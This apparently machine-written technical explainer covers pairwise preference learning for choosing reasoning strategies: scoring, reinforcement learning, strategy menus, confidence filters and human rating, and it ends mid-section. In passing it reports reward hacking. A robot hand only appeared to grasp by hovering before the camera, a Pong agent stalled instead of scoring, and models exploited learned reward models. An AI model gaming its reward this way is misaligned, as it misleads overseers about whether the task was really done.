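# Using pairwise preferences over reasoning to change how an AI system chooses its strategy

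## What the method is and where it came from

Pairwise preference learning trains an AI system on judgements of the form "this attempt is better than that one". When the attempts are pieces of reasoning, the judgements can change which methods the system tries on a problem and how often it tries them. Researchers first developed the idea for robots in the early 2010s, and it later became a standard step in training chatbots.

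A language model might solve word problems in one of two ways. With strategy A (for arithmetic), it calculates step by step in ordinary prose. With strategy C (for code), it writes a short program and runs it. At first it picks A 70% of the time and C the other 30%. One problem might describe a savings account that opens with $500. At the end of every year, the bank adds 3% interest and the owner deposits another $40. The model has to find how many years it takes for the balance to first pass $1,000, and the answer is nine. Strategy A needs nine rounds of multiplying and adding, and the model could make a mistake in any of them, while strategy C needs only a loop of a few lines. On a problem with easy numbers and a confusing story, strategy A could well work better.

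Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied almost exactly this pair in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the ChatGPT of the time got 80.8% right in prose and 79.2% right with programs, but the two methods had different strengths. In 100 problems that only one method had solved, the team found that programs did better at exact computation and at breaking a problem into parts, while prose did better at understanding the question and at reasoning backwards. When they showed the model both solutions and told it to choose wherever the answers disagreed, accuracy rose to 82.6%. The reason for choosing between strategies still applies, although these models are long out of date.

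The same work includes an exact expression for how much choosing can help. Let R(x) be C's chance of solving problem x minus A's chance, and let ρ(x) be the probability that the chooser picks whichever strategy is better on x. If A is at least as good overall, the new error rate is

error = error of A − average of |R(x)| × (ρ(x) − I(x)),

where I(x) is 1 on problems that suit A better and 0 otherwise. Suppose half the problems suit A (90% against 70%) and half suit C (80% against 60%). Always using A gives an error rate of 25%. A chooser that is right four times in five loses 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on the first half and gains 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on the second. The average gain is 0.06, and the error falls to 19%. If the two strategies had the same strengths, R(x) would be near zero everywhere and even a perfect chooser would gain almost nothing.

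### Once around the loop

The method starts by recording episodes. An *episode* is one run of the system on one problem, from the question to the final answer. Its *trajectory* is the full record of that run: the *written reasoning* (the text the model produces while working, which many papers call chain of thought), any calls to tools such as a code interpreter, the results of those calls, and the final answer. A trajectory includes both a *strategy*, which is the high-level approach (the method, the subgoals and their order), and its *execution*, which is the detailed steps that carry it out. In the savings account example, "simulate one year at a time until the balance passes $1,000" is the strategy, and the lines of code are the execution.

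Next, someone pairs an episode that used A with an episode that used C on the same problem and asks a judge which is better. This judgement is called a *comparison*, and some schemes also allow a tie. The judge can be a person or an *automated judge*, which is a language model or a checking program.

Comparisons are awkward to train on, so the next step turns them into *scores*, numbers that express how good an episode or a strategy is. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. With two strategies and plenty of comparisons, one score for each strategy may be enough. To score episodes that nobody has judged, researchers train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from the comparisons how to assign scores.

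The next step uses the scores to change the system's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses what to do. A policy is usually a probability distribution, which in the example is 70% A and 30% C. The *policy adapter* turns preference data into a new policy. It can be as small as a table with one weight per strategy, or it can be a selector that reads the problem before choosing, a set of extra weights attached to the model, or the whole model. If judges mostly preferred the C episodes, a conservative update might move the split to 55% A and 45% C.

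When the adapter is the model itself, the training is often *reinforcement learning*. The system acts and receives a number, the *reward* (here, the score), and the training algorithm makes actions with higher rewards more likely. Training usually also includes a *KL penalty*, which grows as the new policy moves away from the *reference policy*, the system as it was before adaptation. The weight on this penalty is written β, and a large β keeps the changes small.

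The last step is to check the result on new problems. A single attempt can succeed or fail by luck, so evaluators sample many attempts, or *rollouts*, and count how often each strategy succeeds. The loop can then start again, because the changed policy produces different episodes.

### Why compare instead of scoring directly

One objection to having judges score each episode out of ten, though it would be simpler, is that people are bad at it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found it much easier for humans to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, though they based this on their experience of running the experiments and did not measure it separately. They did test whether comparisons are better for learning, using simulated judges that knew the true reward. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons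 worked much better than learning from the true scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

Another reason is that many tasks have no answer to check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, for which a formula for success is hard to write. A judge can compare two attempts without such a formula and without being able to do the task.

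Automated judges have a related problem with scores. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. As an agent improves, its attempts become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time gives them all similar scores, say 0.8 to 0.9. In the example they analysed, repeated scores for the same attempt varied about as much as scores for different attempts. Standard training methods divide each score by the spread within its group, so they magnify this noise when the spread is small. A judge that sees two attempts side by side is more likely to notice which is better.

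### What comparisons add when the answer can be checked

Because word problems have known answers, a program can compare "nine" with the solution and give a *verifiable reward* of 1 or 0 without a judge. This raises the question of why the method compares reasoning at all.

If strategy A leaves out the second year's interest in the savings account example, the balance is about $969 after eight years and $1,038 after nine, so the answer is still nine and the reward is still 1. *FAPO* (2025) calls such cases flawed positives and found that they persist throughout training. Early on they speed up learning, since a weak model has few other ways to reach a right answer. Later they may slow learning by reinforcing unreliable habits. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a small model trained only on final answers had a significantly lower success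 rate on a competition mathematics test when its reasoning also had to be right. This stricter rate seemed to level off at around 64 attempts per problem.

A good strategy can also fail because of one arithmetic mistake. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Strategies*, therefore define a strategy's utility as the probability of a correct solution given that strategy, q(x, s) = P(correct | x, s), with the executing model held fixed. They estimate it by running each strategy 24 times. A strategy that succeeds in 18 of 24 runs is a better choice than one that succeeds in 6, regardless of the result of any single run. Utility depends on both the strategy and the model executing it, so a strategy that suits a model good at code may be a poor one for a model that is not.

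Some researchers isolate the reasoning by pairing attempts that had the same outcome. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used 600 pairs in which both attempts were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not explain a preference, though length and style still could. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly compares software agents' trajectories only with others that had the same test outcome.

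How much this helps is less clear. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained models that reason over images and text, and counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning supported it. Training on final answers alone left the share of answers that met this standard at 47.4%, the same as before training, although plain accuracy rose. Scoring the reasoning of each attempt separately raised the share to 52.3%, and ranking correct attempts against one another raised it to 54.7%. So about two thirds of the improvement came from scoring the reasoning at all, and about a third from comparing attempts.

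### From robots to reasoning models

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. One of the groups followed up with *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), which was motivated by swarm robotics. An expert can rarely say what reward each robot in a swarm should get, and cannot easily demonstrate the behaviour, but can often tell which of two demonstrations went better. In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against the best so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and tries again. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small simulated problems, one of them a model of cancer treatment.

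Later work usually cites the experiment by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watched two video clips of an agent moving about, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The team discarded the pairs marked impossible to compare and trained a reward model to predict the remaining judgments. The agent trained on the reward model's scores while people judged new clips. These judges saw less than 1% of the agent's experience.

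With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. Atari games took 5,500 labels, and the results were mixed. The agent learned a good deal on most games, but with human labels it never got past the first level of Qbert. In the best-known result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that staff also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a clumsier flip. This evidence is limited because each result with human labels on the standard tasks came from a single run, and the researchers themselves judged the backflips.

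Two failures from that project still matter. When the team gathered all the labels at the start instead of throughout training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) next applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where they needed only 5,000 comparisons to change a model's style. For summaries they used 60,000, and the models learned to copy whole sentences. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), this was because the labelers preferred copied sentences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) got better results with the same sequence of comparisons,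 reward model and reinforcement learning, producing summaries that beat the human-written reference ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. In all of this work on language, people judged the finished text, not how the model had arrived at it.

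Research on reasoning then turned away from preferences for a while. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for keeping the usual training objective but replacing the reward model with a checking function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach famous. Its developers left learned reward models out of training on reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, however, brought back preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that checking works only where a reliable checker exists, and that it reduces everything about an attempt to a 0 or a 1.

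### Where the method is used in 2026

One use is routing, which means choosing among models or among modes of one model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes RouteLLM, a router that sends each query to a cheap model or a strong one and learned from human votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. *HRBench* (2026) covers the choice between answering at once and thinking at length. It runs each problem in every available mode and pairs the best mode with an alternative, which yields preference data without a human judge. *RouteJudge* (2026) criticizes the usual tests of routers, which measure whether a router picks the model with the best benchmark score. That model may not be the one users would have preferred given its cost and speed.

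Work on a model's own choice of approach is closer to the example of A and C. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) prompts one model to attempt each of 450 problems in eight ways, including step by step and backwards. It uses the resulting 3,600 attempts to build 3,150 pairs for learning which strategy to choose and a separate 2,680 for learning to carry a strategy out well. Zhang, An and colleagues train a reward model whose input includes only the problem and the plan, not the execution. Adding its score to the reward raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points across three models. For two of the three, though, teaching the model to write out its strategy before starting had already produced a larger gain.

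The third use is training agents on open-ended tasks, where no checker is available. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues have an automated judge compare whole trajectories, including the reasoning and tool calls, and rank them in a knockout tournament. *ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on that ranking, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) applies tournaments to long research reports. The *ArenaRL* agents did substantially better at both travel planning and research than agents trained on single scores. But the two benchmarks introduced with *ArenaRL* also rely on automated evaluation, so some of the measured improvement could reflect only preferences that the training judge and the evaluating judge share.

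## Defining strategies and producing episodes that can be compared

To compare strategies, researchers must first decide how to recognise one in an episode. They use a fixed menu, a combination of settings, a written plan, or a pattern they find in the text afterwards.

### What counts as a strategy

The simplest option is a fixed menu of strategies. In *ARM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave a model four choices: answer directly, reason briefly, write code, or reason at length. The model opens each response with a tag naming its choice, and an experimenter can force a choice by supplying the tag. The researchers forced each choice in turn on a model with 7 billion parameters. On commonsense questions, direct answers were right 84.1% of the time and used about 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while long reasoning was right 84.0% of the time and used 259. On the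 word problems of GSM8K, direct answers were right only 22.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for long reasoning.

A menu of strategies builds up evidence quickly because every problem tests the same few items. But the menu's author may leave out a good approach or include one that the model cannot follow. Wu and colleagues first had to train their models on 10,800 questions with solutions in all four formats. Without that training, the models mixed up the formats, for example by putting a short solution inside the tag for a long one.

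Other researchers vary the model's settings. *AdaReasoner* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small selector that reads a question and chooses three settings for a separate language model: the number of reasoning steps (3 to 10), the temperature (0 to 1 in steps of 0.1), which controls how random the model's word choices are, and an instruction. Each instruction combines one of ten base approaches, such as creative reasoning, with one of ten variations, such as reviewing every step. This gives 8 × 11 × 10 × 10 = 8,800 configurations.

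After training on 100 questions, the selector raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on four varied benchmarks to 80.4%, compared with 72.3% for random settings. Accuracy was 78.6% when the selector could choose only the instruction, 74.7% when it could choose only the number of steps, and 74.1% when it could choose only the temperature. Most of the gain came from choosing the instruction, which is the setting closest to a strategy in the ordinary sense.

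Settings are convenient because they work even on a model whose weights are secret, but a model may use the same method at two temperatures, or different methods at the same temperature. The 8,800 configurations also form about 38.7 million pairs, far too many to compare directly. Wang and colleagues instead scored answers against references and gave the selector a separate output for each setting. Their proof of fast learning applies only when the number of trials is far above 8,800 × ln 8,800, or about 80,000, which would mean well over 800 trials on each of the 100 training questions. The good results from those 100 questions are therefore mainly an experimental finding. They also depended on the model, since a selector trained with a Qwen model did no better than random settings on GPT-4o.

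A written plan can be more specific to the problem. The model writes a short outline with no calculations and no answer, then follows it. For the savings account, it might plan to derive a formula for the balance after n years and solve for n, which differs from both A and C. A judge can compare two plans before either is carried out, and an experimenter can run the same plan many times. Models do not write or follow such plans reliably without practice, so Zhang and colleagues first trained their model on 17,467 checked examples. Another drawback is that a plan usually fits only one problem, so evidence about it does not build up across problems as it does for a menu item.

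The remaining option is to let the model reason freely and look for strategies afterwards. For *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a language model list contrasts between ways of reasoning, such as top-down and bottom-up. They grouped the 4,057 contrasts into six dimensions and labelled each response on all six. Human raters found the results reasonable in 92–97% of cases, compared with 51% for labels from a list of four behaviours that earlier researchers had fixed. But only one rater saw each of the 100 responses, so the study could not measure whether raters agreed.

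This approach can reveal strategies that nobody thought to list in advance. Lee and colleagues also found that models tend to use similar strategies on similar questions, which let them predict a suitable one. When they told models to use the predicted strategy, accuracy on a graduate-level science test rose from 72.7% to 81.0%. But they retried only the questions the models had got wrong, so any second attempt would have produced some of this gain.

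In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) turned patterns of this kind into a menu of strategies. They grouped a model's solutions to mathematics problems by the model's internal activity, which gave them seven candidate strategies, and wrote an instruction for each. They then tested whether each instruction moved new solutions into the matching group more than a placebo instruction of the same length did. Five passed: working in steps, setting up equations, applying a formula, reasoning backwards, and changing one condition to see what follows. The same test is useful for any menu, because a model told to work backwards may still work forwards.

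### Can training teach a model to choose?

Even a good set of strategies is useful only if the model can learn which strategy suits which problem. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve*, using problems where they could control which strategies the model knew. The problems used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, disguised with arbitrary symbols. Results wrapped around after 10, as hours on a clock do after 12.

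The problems came in two types. In an *evaluation* problem, the model gets a starting value and a list of operations and has to find the result. For example, starting from 7, adding 3 gives 10, adding 10 gives 9, and multiplying by 4 gives 3. In an *inversion* problem, the model gets the operations and the result and has to find the starting value.

Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation problems. To use it on an inversion problem, the model has to carry an unknown x through every operation and then solve an equation. Backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes the operations, last one first, which suits inversion problems. If adding 3 and then 1 to a number gives 3, the model subtracts 1 to get 2 and then subtracts 3 to get −1, which wraps around to 10.

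The team trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five operations. One version was trained only on forward solutions, another only on backward ones, and the mixed version on either a forward or a backward solution to each problem, chosen at random. All three scored about 80% on new problems of the same length. The single-strategy versions got almost everything right on the problem type that suited their strategy and about 55–65% on the other type, while the mixed version picked a strategy at random.

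Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward followed. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine operations.

| Version | Before reinforcement learning | After it, on 2–5 operations | After it, on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Mixed | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The mixed version learned to match strategies to problem types within about 40 training steps. Its accuracy kept rising afterwards because its execution was still improving. The backward-only version also got much better at execution, reaching 96.0% on inversion problems. But it had no other strategy and stayed at 11.6% on evaluation problems.

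The results of the single-strategy versions show roughly how much learning to choose strategies and learning to execute them each contributed. Perfect choice with the skills those versions had before reinforcement learning would have given an accuracy of about 68%, while random choice with the skills they had afterwards would have given about 54%. The mixed version needed both better choice and better execution to reach 95.7%.

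The team also trained on sets in which 75% or 90% of the problems were evaluation problems. Forward reasoning rose to roughly the same share of episodes, and accuracy stayed near perfect. A strategy can therefore become more common because the mix of problems has changed, so anyone counting strategies should also count problem types.

These experiments used a small model and artificial problems, each with an obvious best strategy. The reward came from correct answers, so the results show that a model can learn to choose a strategy, but they do not show that comparisons can teach it to. The result also depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times higher, the mixed version ended at 51–54% in three of four configurations, about the level of a single-strategy model. Reinforcement learning never produced a new strategy in these experiments, so it is worth checking that the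 model can carry out every strategy on the list before collecting comparisons.

### Separating a good strategy from a lucky run

A single run of each strategy can easily favour the worse one. Suppose strategy A solves a certain problem 60% of the time and strategy B 50%, and an experimenter runs each once and prefers the one that gets the right answer. A succeeds and B fails in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In the other half, both succeed or both fail, so neither is preferred. Therefore 20 of every 50 preferences, or 40%, favour the worse strategy.

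When strategies come from a fixed menu, errors like these partly average out over many problems. If a plan applies to only one problem, the experimenter has to keep it fixed and execute it repeatedly to average out the errors.

Repeated runs leave some doubt about success rates, and a confidence filter keeps only the pairs for which that doubt is small. A simple version starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k successes in n runs, the posterior distribution for the success rate is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), with mean (k + 1)/(n + 2).

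Suppose one strategy succeeds in 17 of 24 runs and another in 12 of 24. The distributions for their success rates are Beta(18, 8), with a mean of 0.69, and Beta(13, 13), with a mean of 0.50. The means differ by 0.19, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.13, which gives about a 93% chance that the first strategy is better. If the first strategy had succeeded in only 16 runs, the chance would be about 88%. A 90% threshold would therefore keep the pair in the first case and drop it in the second. Zhang and colleagues apply this threshold to pairs drawn from eight plans per problem.

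For strategies A and B above, the filter would keep the correct preference about 27% of the time, keep the wrong one about 2% of the time, and discard the pair the rest of the time. The share of wrong preferences in the data would fall from 40% to about 8%. But each pair would take 48 runs instead of two, and most of those runs would go unused. The filter is also less strict than "90%" sounds. If two strategies both succeeded half the time, it would still label one of them better in about one case in five.

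A confidence threshold is less reliable when the experimenter checks it after every few runs and stops as soon as it is met. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) gives an example from systems that plan by simulating the effects of their actions. The test paired episodes with a full and a reduced planning budget and recorded whether the reduction turned a failure into a success, turned a success into a failure or changed nothing. In one case, testing stopped after 20 pairs with a probability of 0.956 that the reduced budget was good enough. On a full set of 100 pairs, the probability was 0.510. In another case, where testing had stopped after 80 pairs, the probability hardly changed. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this problem. Rerunning some of the pairs that passed can show how often the filter is wrong.

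### What to hold fixed and what to log

Both episodes in a pair need the same problem in the same wording, the same tools and the same starting state. If one strategy has better conditions than the other, repeated runs will not make the comparison fair. For a software agent, keeping the starting state the same means restoring the original files before each run, so that the second episode does not start with changes made during the first.

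Machine resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test for coding agents, between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. Real differences between strategies can be much smaller. In *ARM*, for example, the average accuracies of brief reasoning and code differed by only 1.6 points.

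The same limit on time or computing can affect two strategies differently. On a hard competition test, the 7-billion-parameter model of Wu and colleagues averaged 4,130 tokens for long reasoning and 1,821 for code. A limit of 2,000 tokens would hurt long reasoning far more, so the comparisons would favour code partly because of the limit. Results published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026 suggest that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. It usually makes sense to give both strategies the same limit, high enough that few episodes reach it. If the finished system will work under a tight limit, the experiment should use that limit instead.

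For each episode, the log should include:

- the problem and its type
- the strategy that the experimenter requested and the one that the model actually used
- the probability with which the system chose that strategy
- the model version, the prompt, the temperature and the random seed
- the full trajectory, including tool errors
- the tokens and time used, and whether the episode finished or ran into a limit
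- the result of any check on the answer

The record of each episode needs to list the requested strategy and the strategy the model actually used separately. If a model ignores an instruction to write code and solves the problem in prose, its success is evidence for the prose strategy.

### Making sure that rare strategies appear

A system that picks strategy A 95% of the time and strategy C otherwise will produce only about five C episodes in every hundred. Cui and colleagues found that the imbalance can be even stronger on individual problems, where repeated attempts tend to follow one dominant strategy. If that strategy fails, all the attempts may fail, leaving no successful episode to compare with the failed ones.

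The most direct solution is to run every strategy on every problem, as *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* does with its eight prompts. This takes a lot of compute when there are many strategies, so Cui and colleagues compromise. On each problem, they run each of their five strategies twice and the model without instructions twice, for a total of 12 runs. They then add an average of ten more runs per problem, assigning them where a mixture of successes and failures is most likely.

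The model trained with this method solved 26% of the problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, compared with 17% after ordinary training with the same number of runs. Replacing its five strategies with five generic instructions, such as "planning" and "analogical reasoning", lowered the method's result to 19%. The gain seems to depend on choosing strategies that the model can use, though all the models were from one family and had at most 7 billion parameters.

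Another way to keep rare strategies in the data is to sample strategies according to their current scores. Wang and colleagues use Boltzmann exploration, in which the chance of choosing an option with score Q is proportional to exp(Q/τ). If one strategy has a score of 1 and another has a score of 0, the system chooses the higher-scoring one 56% of the time at τ = 4, 73% at τ = 1, and 98% at τ = 0.25. Training starts with a high τ and gradually lowers it. If the log includes these probabilities, an analyst can later correct for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to episodes in which the system chose an unlikely strategy.

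Rare strategies can also disappear during training. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning settled on long reasoning within about ten steps because it was the most accurate format. They call this *format collapse*. To prevent it, they multiply the reward for a correct answer by the number of episodes in the group divided by the number of those episodes that used the same format. In a group with one code episode and seven long-reasoning episodes, the reward for a correct answer is multiplied by 8 for code and by 8/7 for long reasoning. They phase out this bonus by the end of training, since otherwise the model might learn to prefer a worse format just because it is rare. *ADaPT* (2026), which trains a model to choose between long reasoning and a short answer, instead generates balanced numbers of episodes in both modes.

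### Whole episodes, plans or single steps

The experimenter also has to decide how much of each episode to compare. Comparing whole episodes makes sense when the final result matters most or when the plan is hard to separate from the work. The judge can then see whether the plan succeeded, but the preference applies to the strategy and the execution together. If a C episode loses because of a typo in the program, training on that comparison may discourage the system from writing programs in general.

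Comparing only the plans teaches the model which approach to choose, but not how to avoid arithmetic mistakes. It works best when repeated runs have shown how often each plan succeeds, because otherwise a judge can only guess from how sensible the plan looks.

Comparing single steps teaches the system how to carry out a strategy. The two episodes are identical up to a certain point and then take different next steps, so the judge can see what that one decision changed. In the savings account example, one continuation might add the interest before the deposit and the other after it. Both still simulate the account year by year, so the comparison doesn't show whether simulation was a good idea.

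*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical tradeoff between comparing whole trajectories and comparing single steps when agents carry out long tasks. Comparisons of whole trajectories give a stable signal but do not show which part caused the success or failure. Comparisons of steps can show this, but their estimates are noisy because each step usually gets only a few rollouts. Running 24 continuations from every step of a 20-step episode would take 480 runs. Some actions also have value only in combination. For example, opening a fridge achieves little unless the agent then takes out the apple it needs.

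One method compares groups of actions that complete a subtask. It divides an expert's trajectory into groups and has the agent produce an alternative to each, from the same starting point and with the same number of actions. It then estimates the value of each group by letting the agent finish the task several times from where the group ends. Equal length makes the comparison fairer, but it can also cut off an alternative that needs more actions to succeed.

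Written reasoning has no such obvious actions, but it can be divided where the approach changes. *When2Think* (2026) describes a method that treats words such as "Alternatively" and "Wait" as signs that a new approach is starting. This helps when a model tries one strategy, abandons it and succeeds with another, because a single label for the whole episode would credit the wrong strategy or mix the two. But the words are only rough clues, since a model may write "Wait" before checking a sum and then continue with the same strategy.

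## Collecting comparisons from people

Once the system has produced pairs of episodes, people can say which episode in each pair is better. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this on a modest scale in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, to find out whether training had improved a model's reasoning about legal cases. They drew 500 cases from their test set, covering criminal, civil and administrative law, with both short and long descriptions of the facts. They paired the new model's reasoning with that of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, in half of the cases, and with that of Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, in the other half.

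Three people with legal training then read each pair. They saw the two pieces of reasoning in random order, without the models' names, and picked a winner or a tie for helpfulness and for factual correctness. A model won a case only if at least two of the three preferred its reasoning; otherwise the case counted as a tie. Other collections follow similar steps but differ in who the raters are, what they see and how the organisers check the votes.

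### Choosing raters and writing the question

Raters need to know enough to notice a mistake. Legal reasoning requires lawyers, while the savings account problem requires only people who understand compound interest and can read a short program. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a platform for judging agents that search the web and write long reports. Its 17 raters were university students and industry researchers, who asked about subjects from health to culture. The developers suggest that specialised subjects may need expert raters as agents improve, while a wider public is more useful for learning what general users expect.

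Another option is to have users judge work on their own problems. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users over four months. Each user supplied a dataset and a request, and two of 12 language models each analysed the data and wrote a report. These users know what they need from an analysis, but they may not know enough statistics to see when one is wrong.

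Raters asked "Which reasoning is better?" may apply different standards, with one looking for clarity and another for errors. This is a good reason to ask about helpfulness and correctness separately, as in the legal study. In *AVCORP* (2026), two raters compared reasoning about a game in which an investigator tries to work out which players are evil. The evidence usually fitted several answers, so the raters judged the reasoning regardless of whether its conclusion was right.

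*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) has a useful routine for testing instructions, although its raters judged whether two pieces of reasoning were the same, not which was better. All the raters first label a shared set of examples, then meet to compare their judgements and settle the unclear cases. After that, they label the rest independently.

When comparisons are used to change how a system chooses its strategy, raters should judge each approach separately from its execution. They could say which approach the system should try first on a similar problem, and then which attempt made fewer mistakes in carrying out its approach.

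### What the raters see

Raters who see only the final answer reward results. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used votes from a public site where people ask two unnamed AI agents to build the same website and vote for the version they prefer. The dataset, Arena Webdev Preferences, has 6,858 comparisons, 6,390 of them released. It includes both agents' traces, so researchers can look for the ways of working that led to popular websites. But people voted on the finished sites, so their votes don't show whether an agent planned well or got lucky.

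The team removed ties and kept only pairs where the websites built successfully and the user had spent between one and ten minutes trying them. A strategy that often produces code that won't build would therefore look better in this dataset than it is.

Showing people only the answers can also put models that reason at length at a disadvantage. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a language model. Visitors to a website then compared the models' answers side by side, without seeing the reasoning. One model, which had learned to reason at length, got the best score on a competition mathematics test but ranked eighth in the votes. In 8.6% of its answers, it had used up its limit on reasoning, and the site had to ask it for a final answer.

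Raters who see the full trajectory can give credit for a sound method even when bad luck spoiled the result, but they may also reward an agent for describing its work well. On Deep Research Comparator, raters saw two agents' steps and reports side by side, voted for the better report, and could vote individual steps and passages up or down. The team collected 1,281 votes on steps and 593 on passages over 176 questions. GPT Researcher had the best-rated reports but the lowest share of upvotes on its steps, at 75%, compared with 90–91% for the other two agents. The developers think this was because GPT Researcher runs several agents in parallel and shows brief, abstract messages in a loose order. Training on the step votes could therefore teach an agent to write better progress messages without improving its research.

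The votes on passages were closer to the votes on whole reports. The totals suggest that the published table of counts has its step and passage columns swapped. If so, upvotes made up 89% and 90% of the passage votes for the two leading agents and 79% for the agent that came last.

Raters may also skim long trajectories. The PDF reports in DSArena average 3,189 words, so reading two at 240 words a minute would take about 27 minutes. Someone with less time will mostly notice charts, tables and headings. Sun and colleagues suggest that users often look quickly for the main findings and do not fully check the methods.

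A summary takes less time to read, but it may leave out the step that went wrong, and the rater has to rely on whoever wrote it.

The evidence on displays is indirect, since none of these collections showed the same episodes in different ways. A small pilot could test the effect of display directly by showing the same 50 pairs to two groups of raters, one seeing only the answers and the other seeing the full trajectories, and counting how many verdicts differ.

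### Blinding, ties and attention checks

The next step is to randomise which episode appears on the left. Suppose raters who can't decide choose the left side 60% of the time. If strategy C is always on the left, it gets 60% of the undecided votes without being any better. If the sides are randomised, each strategy gets about half.

Hiding the system's name prevents people from voting for a brand. DSArena users choose one of the two models, but they don't know which side it is on until they have voted. Strategies are harder to hide than names, because anyone who sees the full trajectory can tell whether the system wrote a program or prose. A rater who likes programs may then vote for strategy C regardless of the problem. Showing only the answers avoids this, but it also hides the reasoning.

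Raters also need a way to say that neither episode is better. During the pilot of Deep Research Comparator, the only options were "Agent A is better" and "Agent B is better", so anyone who saw no difference had to guess. The released version adds "Tie" and "Both are bad", and RSI Arena offers the same four choices. Of the votes that counted in RSI Arena's first round, 1,003 picked a winner, 159 were ties and 129 were "both are bad". Huang and colleagues counted both ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side in their ratings. The two are worth separating when choosing strategies, because a tie between two good episodes means that either strategy will do, while two bad episodes suggest that the system needs a third strategy.

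RSI Arena had several rules for removing careless votes. The organisers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. They also dropped every vote from browsers whose votes mostly failed this test, excluded their own votes, and filtered out other noisy ones. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed. In the second round, 1,319 of 1,444 passed.

The organisers also planted attention checks, which were pairs with one off-topic answer, and voters passed 100 of 102. Nearly a quarter of the ordinary votes in the first round still failed the other rules. An off-topic answer is easy to spot, so this check mainly catches people who are not reading at all. A harder check for reasoning would plant an error in one solution of a pair, such as a missing year of interest.

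### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

Having several people judge the same pairs shows how much the verdicts depend on the rater. The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which two raters agree, but some of this agreement is chance. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs, with no ties, and each prefers C 60% of the time. Two people voting at random in these proportions would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

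κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, even if some have skipped some pairs:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

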